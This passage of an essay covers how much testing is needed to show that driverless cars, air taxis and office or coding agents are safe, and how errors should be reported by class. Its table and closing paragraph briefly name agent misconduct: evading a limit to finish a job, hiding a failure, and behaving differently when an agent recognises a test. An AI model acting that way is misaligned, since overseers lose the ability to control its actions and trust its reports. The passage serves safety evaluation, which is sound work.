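Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this to American drivers, whose death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the driverless death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles if that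 rate were similar to the human one.

Testing safety claims about more frequent harms takes much less driving. American drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough.

Airlines set a far higher standard. Holbrook and colleagues put the risk of a fatal accident at about 2 in 10 million commercial jet flights. To show that it was as safe, an air taxi company would need 15 million flights without a fatal accident. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each making 20 flights a day, would take about 20 years to fly that many. Regulators may accept a lower standard for small aircraft, which crash much more often than airliners.

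The rule also applies to office and coding agents. An agent that has completed 10,000 tasks without deleting anything important could still make that mistake in up to 0.03% of tasks. A company that gave it a million tasks a month could see up to 300 such deletions each month.

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use, that the software stays the same and that each mile or task is an independent trial. The last assumption fails when the systems share a flaw. For example, driving a thousand cars all summer won't reveal a flaw that only snow triggers, however many miles they cover.

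### When measured results are enough

Defenders of automation can reply that measured results matter more than arguments about kinds of error, and they are right where measurements exist. A measured accident rate already includes both the new errors that automation introduces and the accidents that a human operator would have prevented, even if nobody can tell which are which. Waymo's reported 82% fall in injury crashes is therefore better evidence about its cars than either the 94% figure or the IIHS estimate of a third.

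Such measurements require a system already in wide use, harm that is frequent and reliably recorded, and people doing comparable work. City driving meets these conditions for injuries, but not yet for deaths. Waymo's 271 million miles would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's minimum even if nobody had died. Air taxis have no such record, since Wisk made the first flight of its current aircraft only in December 2025. In office work, people often fail to notice wrong values, so a low count of reported errors may not show that errors are rare.

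A good average also cannot rule out a rare shared failure. Outcome data arrive only after the public has borne the risk, so regulators have to base their first decisions on other evidence. Kalra and Paddock recommend new testing methods alongside rules that can change as evidence comes in.

### What to report for each kind of error

Where outcomes are not yet available, a sound claim would estimate the accidents removed, the new errors and the lost rescues separately for each class of error. For a vehicle or aircraft, these might include:

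| Class | Human errors removed | New errors to measure | Rescues to test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | Distraction, noticing a hazard too late | Misread signs, false obstacles | Spotting a faulty sensor |
| Knowledge | Forgotten or unknown procedures | False assumptions built into every copy | Working out a fault that no procedure covers |
| Judgement | Flying on into cloud, misjudging a gap | Applying the wrong rule first | Choosing where to land after a malfunction |
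| Goal | Speeding, skipping checks to save time | Evading a limit to finish the job, hiding a failure | Refusing an unsafe instruction |
| Execution slip | Pressing the wrong switch | Malformed or repeated commands | Recovering when a command fails |

Each entry needs a rate per mile, flight or task, with an upper bound on that rate and the conditions in which the company tested it. For new errors, the company should also report how many copies of the system could fail at once. To estimate how often a human crew would have prevented an accident that the machine would not, the company could test the machine in a simulator on malfunctions that crews have handled, including rare and difficult ones.

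Goal errors need the most testing because skilled agents rarely commit severe acts. When the company calculates the upper bound, it should exclude runs that the agent recognised as tests. The bound covers only the kinds of misconduct that the tests could detect.
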